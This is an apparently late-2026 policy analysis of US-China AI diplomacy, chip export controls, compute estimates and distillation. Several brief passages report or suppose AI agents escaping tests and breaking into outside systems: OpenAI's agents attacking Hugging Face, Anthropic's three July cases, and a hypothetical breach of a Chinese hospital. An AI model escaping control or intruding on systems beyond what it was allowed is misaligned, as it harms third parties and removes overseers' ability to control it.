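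CCTV's second condition was that Washington prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and argued that the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks.

China has also floated "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This resembles what Western safety researchers ask for.

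### What Chinese experts recommend

Chinese specialists who write about the talks mostly support them and want them to stay narrow. AI Safety in China collected their views around the May summit and noted that these specialists influence the domestic debate but don't speak for the government.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic". She would start with exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries, among other things, that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao would build on what the two countries have already said about nuclear weapons by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out more detailed red lines. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

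Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts talks on cyberattacks and loss of control over AI but warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, sound more alarmed. They warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argue that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world towards a solution.

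Other commentators are more hostile. According to Asia Times, many in Chinese state media argue that Washington asked for talks because it fears losing the race, and that it will tighten its controls anyway. They also argue that more pressure will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri came closer to proposing a limit in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. None of the proposals that AI Safety in China collected includes a pause or a cap on training. Even the Chinese experts who worry most about AI are mainly asking for shared definitions, tests and warnings.

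### American rules on American laboratories

The US government restricts American AI laboratories more than its public statements suggest. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a process for testing the strongest models before release. Security agencies measure a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of frontier models. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which gives this account, stresses that the process is voluntary and that CAISI cannot block a release.

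But the US government has blocked releases by other means. It used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because it feared foreign adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. The Center for American Progress says the controls covered both Mythos and Fable and took them off the market for weeks. OpenAI also agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. A lab that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" test. The Center calls the whole arrangement a "secret, de facto licensing system".

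The federal framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration had reportedly considered acting against them, but American technology companies objected. American frontier models therefore now face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do.

The Center for American Progress concludes that Washington has already mostly met CCTV's second condition. It adds that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An Illinois law will also require independent audits of frontier AI from January 2028.

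That conclusion seems too generous. CCTV asked for proof, and the administration has kept its framework secret. Members of Congress and many organisations, including the centre, have demanded that it publish the text, and others have sued to get it. Officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its test results. Nobody in Beijing can check whether a secret rule binds OpenAI. The audits are more than a year away and come from a single state. The order on Fable 5 kept foreigners from using an American product, so Beijing may well see it as one more technology restriction.

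American rules also cover only the testing and release of models, leaving laboratories free to train what they like. If Washington asked China to accept the same rules, it would be asking for roughly what DeepSeek has just promised voluntarily.

Trump doesn't present even these measures as a policy of restraint. On the day of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. That month he also said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

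"We can't pause," Bessent said on September 8. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress says this could mean that the United States would reconsider if China agreed to pause too, or that China's refusal is a convenient excuse. American negotiators could find out by asking China whether it would slow down on equal terms, as the centre urged them to do. Neither government has reported that anyone asked. For now, Beijing wants proof that the United States restrains its own companies.

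### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue, according to Fudan University's history of the talks. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint statement. Both called the discussion constructive (the Chinese description is in the headline of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). Each account also included a complaint that the other left out: the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their technology.

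Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This time both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words. It was a political statement, with no inspections and no definition of human control. Both gave up little by agreeing, since neither had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But it shows that the two governments can agree on a statement about AI when the danger is obvious and neither loses anything commercially.

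The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff had led the talks without the backing of a permanent institution that both understood frontier models and had authority over them.

Unofficial talks continued in November 2025, when more than 30 Chinese and American experts met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue on AI and international security. They worked through specific scenarios to develop a system of risk tiers and to understand what each side means by "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Official negotiators could start from this work if they wanted a shared definition.

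### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society. Bessent did confirm the plan in interviews and listed talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit.

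The two sides described the talks differently. Guo spoke of promoting AI development and improving its governance for the benefit of all countries. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. That goal is hard to reconcile with China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took four months.

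### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, in New York on September 20 and talked for eight hours, mostly about trade. China's commerce ministry said the meeting included the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). So trade officials now run the AI talks. Bessent is close to Trump, which helps, but Asia Society points out that the Treasury has little history in AI and that his staff is small.

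Xi was in Washington later that week, and each government published its own summary when he left. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both summaries, which agree on two points: the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The two governments even use different names for the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The Americans also promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese promised it "in November". These small differences show that the governments had not settled on a shared text.

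They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government mentioned a limit on developing AI.

### How the incident channel might work

The channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese security officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might assume the US government had ordered it. US officials could use the channel to tell them that it was an accident, which company was responsible and how to stop it.

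Before that call, the laboratory would have to notice the escape and tell its government. Anthropic found its three July cases only when it reviewed old transcripts. American officials would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and reach someone in Beijing who understood the problem and could act on it.

The governments have not explained any of these steps. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu's commentator saw a trap in that wording, because whoever decides what counts as a serious threat controls when the channel gets used. He also pointed out that China had not said which agency would answer.

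Asia Society thinks neither government has an obvious candidate. Few people have both real authority and the ability to test frontier models.

Older hotlines between the US and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao told them that an AI channel would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. He also thinks it could work without much trust, because both sides know they are vulnerable.

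An episode from the spring of 2026 shows the kind of mistake that worries him and Xiao. According to a CNN report based on four sources and retold by Huxiu, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine information on a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report on it and found the claim baseless. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu's commentator suggests that it led to the channel. His only evidence is the timing, and neither government has confirmed a link.

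Chinese officials seem to want something more detailed than a phone line. On October 2, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a CCTV account that often signals official thinking, published an agenda for November titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article suggested that the two sides define "major risk" and "serious loss of control", then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information. It also suggested consequences for a government that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that both sides had left specific questions for November because time had been very short in September.

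### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent similarly said in a speech on November 10 that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, while their governments were arguing over new American chip restrictions. Their opening remarks were mostly about their friendship, trade and Iran, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

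The main AI result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

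This understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also has a weaker basis, because the public account comes from Bessent's interview, whereas the Lima statement appeared in both governments' written summaries. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding applies to how armed forces use AI and would not affect how a company trains or releases a model.

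It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Huxiu reported in September that it would be held in Shenzhen, and on November 24, five days after the presidents' meeting, Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent did not mention a session when he discussed the trip's results. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the dialogue. Neither side has announced a session, so the exchange on testing that Bessent promised remains unconfirmed.

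The incident channel does not seem to be operating either. On November 10, Bessent still spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Measured against a modest proposal

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress suggested five steps the two governments could take, each of which it thought was possible without mutual trust. It aimed to get them talking about pacing and did not expect a treaty.

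| What the centre proposed | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September, with no sign yet that it is working |
| A narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development | Not agreed |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue, due in November, with no public commitment to discuss pacing |
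| A joint declaration that both countries will openly share research on aligning and controlling AI | Not agreed |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on misalignment and loss of control | Separate summaries that refer only to "risks and benefits" |

The governments achieved the first item on paper and part of the third. The most damaging gap is probably the lack of an agreed definition of a serious incident. Without one, officials can't know when to use an incident channel, and any agreement to slow down in an emergency would need the same kind of threshold. CCTV's first condition and Yuyuan Tantian's agenda both began with this question, so the Americans would not have had to persuade China to discuss it.

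The centre suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting the Chinese officials ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what American researchers are seeing and how they are responding. The briefing would also give Beijing some of the evidence about American companies that CCTV demanded.

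The research declaration is the only proposal that either country could carry out alone. The centre argues that keeping a safety technique secret brings little lasting advantage and makes it more likely that someone else will build a model they can't control. If American laboratories published their methods and Chinese developers used them in open-weight models, everyone who downloaded those models would benefit. But some of these methods also make a model better at following instructions, and therefore a better product, so American companies may not want to give them to Moonshot or Alibaba for free.

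## Chips and chipmaking tools

Hardware is the West's strongest source of leverage over Chinese AI developers. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan supply nearly everything needed to make the best ones. The US government has restricted sales to China since October 2022. China has far less compute as a result, but its developers have stayed within months of the frontier, partly because many of the restricted chips still reach them.

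### Where a government can refuse a sale

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and Google, Amazon and AMD design others. The main Chinese designers are Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend, and Cambricon. The US government's most direct option is to ban Nvidia from exporting finished chips.

Nvidia has no factories, so TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages the chips it designs. China's best chip factories, owned by SMIC in Shanghai, are well behind TSMC's. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

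A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and placed right beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. China's CXMT is trying to catch up, but no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

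Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck for Huawei. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained a TSMC processor and Korean memory, according to a teardown, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts this year. Huawei seems to have designed half of its 2026 output around slower, more ordinary memory that CXMT can supply.

The hardest chipmaking tools to replace are the lithography machines that print the circuits. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older deep ultraviolet machines use 193. SMIC has only the older kind. It can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, so it gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Epoch expects this to hold SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least 2030, while TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres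 by 2028.

If Washington blocks a shipment of chips, a Chinese laboratory is affected within months, whereas blocking a shipment of lithography machines takes years to have an effect because it reduces the number of chips Huawei can make later. But the machines are much easier to control, because ASML sells only a few hundred a year, knows where they are and sends engineers to maintain them, while Nvidia sells millions of chips.

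### Thresholds, licences and blacklists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and so do some weaker ones with high performance for their size.

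A licence lets a particular exporter sell to a particular customer. BIS announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it almost always refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve a sale with conditions. An administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market for a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold or asking Congress.

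BIS also keeps a blacklist of companies, the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed company even with goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, and Zhipu is on it too. In September 2025 BIS expanded the list to cover subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the expansion within weeks as part of a trade truce, after China retaliated with curbs on rare earths. Ng reports that the two governments have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027.

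American rules also apply to foreign companies. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the US government claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC's and Samsung's factories use many American tools, so neither company can freely make advanced AI chips or memory for Huawei.

### From the first controls to the H20

The October 2022 rules covered chips and chipmaking tools. They restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, one of the two models, with R1, that made it famous.

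In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as a test for export restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing power but more memory. It was therefore weak for training models but good for running them. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of chipmaking tools.

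The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, its last month in office. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In April 2025 the US administration, citing national security, told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it. Washington did not ask for anything related to AI safety in return for the licences.

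### The H200

Trump went much further in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, called this "a complete U-turn". The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and is good for training AI models. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

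TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips have to pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff, before they go on to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives these terms and reports that Beijing restricted the imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. In November, around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

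Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. Its data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so the sales to China were about 2% of that revenue. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

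### The rule of November 2026

By then the US government was tightening its controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Renting chips in another country's data centre had often been legal. BIS began to study the practice in the summer, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

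BIS released the new rule just as Trump was leaving for Asia, and it took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, or a little over a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

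The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. It exempts many purchases by American companies in those countries. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions another exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use, which may matter a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba. The rule also formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model weights.

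The timing may have been tactical. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before he meets Xi. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure at home over reports that it had ignored smuggling. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act.

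### What may be sold to China in December 2026

| Item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips | Not allowed |
| H200 and chips of similar power | BIS decides case by case; Beijing restricts imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H20 and weaker data centre chips above the threshold | BIS decides case by case; Beijing discourages purchases |
| HBM sold separately | Licence required, and BIS normally refuses |
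| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | The Dutch government does not allow sales |
| Advanced deep ultraviolet machines | Dutch licence required |
| Many older chipmaking tools | Allowed, except to some factories and blacklisted companies |
| Advanced chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Licence required above a combined TPP of 12 million |

Congress may soon make the top row harder to change. On December 8 a senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defence bill, which contains three export control measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of their chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools. The bill would also require BIS to license remote access, so a later administration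 could not simply drop the November rule (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

Neither chamber had voted on this text by December 9, but Congress nearly always passes the defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, got a similar measure removed from the bill. This year's bills gained support after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips, which it denies (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

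As things stand, the H200 would remain legal to sell to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as one generation behind the chips the bill targets.

### The allies and the MATCH Act

Washington can't control chipmaking tools alone. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration asked it to refuse. In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to broader restrictions. That July Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Dutch did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch added two older models a year later.

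These controls have gaps. SMIC bought many deep ultraviolet machines before the controls began, and Chinese factories can still buy some tools that help with advanced chips. The allies have a lot to lose from closing these gaps. China accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024. South Korea is also exposed, because Samsung and SK Hynix have memory factories in China.

The MATCH Act is meant to push the allies harder. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the House version is softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that companies can now sell to China. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers use American parts in their machines, so the ban would restrict them even if their governments did nothing.

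That would probably tighten the controls in the short run, but it would also give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design American parts out of their machines, and their governments a reason to be less helpful next time. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers added them to the defence bill in July (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

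### How much compute each side has

Researchers usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips, but these come to only 880,000 H100-equivalents because each is weaker than an H100. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6%. The difference is probably larger in practice, since Nvidia's software gets more out of each chip.

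The United States has about seven times as much installed compute as China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The range is wide because nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer the number from other data. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Differences in how the two countries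 classify goods might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Chinese companies also had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres this year, and the figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian site summarising a South China Morning Post report. The forecast predates the November rule. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed alone bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

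If he is right, better enforcement could do more than further bans on chip sales. Smuggled chips are already in China, but Washington can still restrict access to rented ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government would need something like a "know your customer" scheme to find out how China uses this compute. The November rule will have the same problem because it depends on what exporters know about their customers.

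### What a shortage costs in time

A shortage of compute does not stop a laboratory for ever, because the amount available keeps growing. Suppose that "effective compute", which combines more chips with more efficient methods, grows by a factor g each year. A laboratory that has k times less than the leader will reach the leader's present level after t years, where gᵗ = k. Solving for t gives:

t = ln k / ln g

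If the shortage is fivefold (k = 5) and yearly growth is twelvefold (g = 12), the delay is t = 1.61 / 2.48 = 0.65 years, or about eight months. These values of k and g are assumptions, and the table gives the delay in months for some others.

| Shortage (k) | g = 3.3 | g = 12 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 | 11 | 8 |
| 25 | 32 | 16 | 11 |

The left-hand column uses the growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, about 3.3 times a year according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The column leaves out improvements in methods, so it overstates the delay. The bottom row roughly matches the difference between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

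The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so each doubling of the shortage adds the same amount of time, a little over three months when g is 12. If Chinese laboratories rent a third of their compute abroad and the November rule cuts off all of it, their shortage would grow by half and the delay would grow by two months. Faster progress also shortens the delay, but it doesn't reduce the gap in compute. At g = 12, an eight-month delay still means having a fifth as much compute.

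The formula leaves out every difference between the two sides except chips. Chinese laboratories can copy published methods and distil American models, which lets them catch up with less compute. They can also put a larger share of their compute into one training run, while American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. But a laboratory with few chips can run fewer experiments, so its methods may improve more slowly. The formula also holds k constant, though American companies may well add chips faster than Chinese ones can.

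As a rough check, America's sevenfold lead in installed compute implies a delay of nine or ten months at g = 12. Most measurements of the gap between published models are shorter, at about three to seven months. This suggests that Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of compute, though public models are an imperfect guide to what either side has.

### Do the controls bind, or do they help Huawei?

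Supporters of the controls point to Huawei's difficulties. At its September conference, Huawei moved up the training version of its next Ascend chip by nine months but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that Huawei would fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its production. Epoch AI reached a similar result by estimating how many chips Huawei's memory supplies could support. It thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory.

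Chinese developers feel the shortage too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a home market without Nvidia, which they had never had. Nvidia had 66% of that market in 2024, and Bernstein analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware expect its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. Other analysts expect domestic chips to take 90% of the market eventually (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI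 accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the same shift.

These market shares are weaker evidence than they look. If Nvidia left China, Chinese chips would have 100% of the market even if production hadn't increased. Training models depends on total compute, and Huawei still produces very little of it. Beijing was also funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and set up its national chip fund in 2014.

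But the critics are right that Beijing has changed what it wants. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much processing power as everything Huawei will make this year. Beijing is keeping most of them out even though Chinese companies are short of compute. It would be unlikely to do that unless it cared more about building up Huawei than about helping Alibaba and ByteDance this year.

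A ban on chip sales gives Huawei more customers, while restrictions on tools and memory prevent it from serving them. Banning chips alone would probably backfire on Washington, since Huawei could spend the extra revenue on better factories. Together, the two kinds of control seem to work until about 2030. After that, their effect depends on whether China can build its own advanced lithography machines and whether Huawei's plan to stack processors vertically succeeds. If the two governments negotiated a limit on frontier AI in the next few years, the controls would still be effective.

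### Buying time or buying a limit

Washington could withhold chips to keep Chinese developers behind, which would give American laboratories some room to slow down for safety work without losing their lead. Or it could offer chips to Beijing in return for accepting a limit. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group describes a similar choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing export controls, and considers a path between the two more likely than either.

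Washington can't use the same chip both to slow Chinese AI development and to bargain with Beijing, because selling it for a concession shortens the delay, while a promise never to sell it removes it from the negotiation. Fairly strict controls can win Washington larger concessions in a later deal, but only if Beijing believes that Washington is willing to make one. An 18-month congressional ban would make Trump's offers less credible, because he could not approve Blackwell sales on his own authority.

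A trade would also have to offer something Beijing wants. Washington has already approved H200 sales in return for a 25% tariff, and Beijing has left most of the chips in a warehouse. Beijing would presumably care more about Blackwell chips, memory or lithography machines. Those would also shorten the delay most. A lithography machine would keep doing so for many years, and nobody could take it back if China later ignored the limit.

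Rented compute looks like a better offer. Chinese laboratories clearly want it, and Washington could let them use more of it in approved data centres abroad while they kept to the limit, then cut off their access if they didn't. Washington could keep strict controls on tools and memory in the meantime, so some of the delay would remain. Beijing might still refuse, because its best laboratories would depend on servers that an American president could turn off.

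There is no sign that the two governments have discussed such a trade. So far Washington has relaxed its chip controls in exchange for money and better trade relations. The Treasury is now involved in both subjects, though, since Bessent leads the AI talks with China and his department helped write the November rule.

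## Access to American models

Chinese developers make up for part of their chip shortage by learning from American companies. Much of this learning is ordinary and hard to prevent. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and laboratories in both countries have built on it ever since. Developers also learn from their competitors' products. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and published few details of its training, but competitors could still see that a model got better at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length before it answered. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 along with its own method for training such a model.

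The learning goes both ways. The essay *America First* notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use.

Distillation is different because it requires access to the American models themselves, and American companies can refuse that.

### How distillation works

A laboratory that wants its model to be better at, say, fixing software bugs would go through roughly these steps:

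1. Write the queries. The laboratory prepares many thousands of tasks that cover the skill.
2. Collect the answers. It sends the tasks to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves what comes back, preferably with the reasoning.
3. Filter them. It throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. Train on the rest. Its own model, the "student", learns to predict each token of the saved answers.

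In step 4, the laboratory adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the query, yₜ is the next token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave to that token. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write. Laboratories use the same calculation to train models on ordinary web text.

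The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how well distillation can work. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error.

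But distillation requires a student model that is already capable. It doesn't give a laboratory the teacher's weights or architecture, or the chips to train a model that large. The amount of text is also small. Anthropic says three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 32 billion tokens, or 0.1% of a typical 30-trillion-token training dataset. So a laboratory can use distillation to finish a model, but it still has to do the expensive early training itself.

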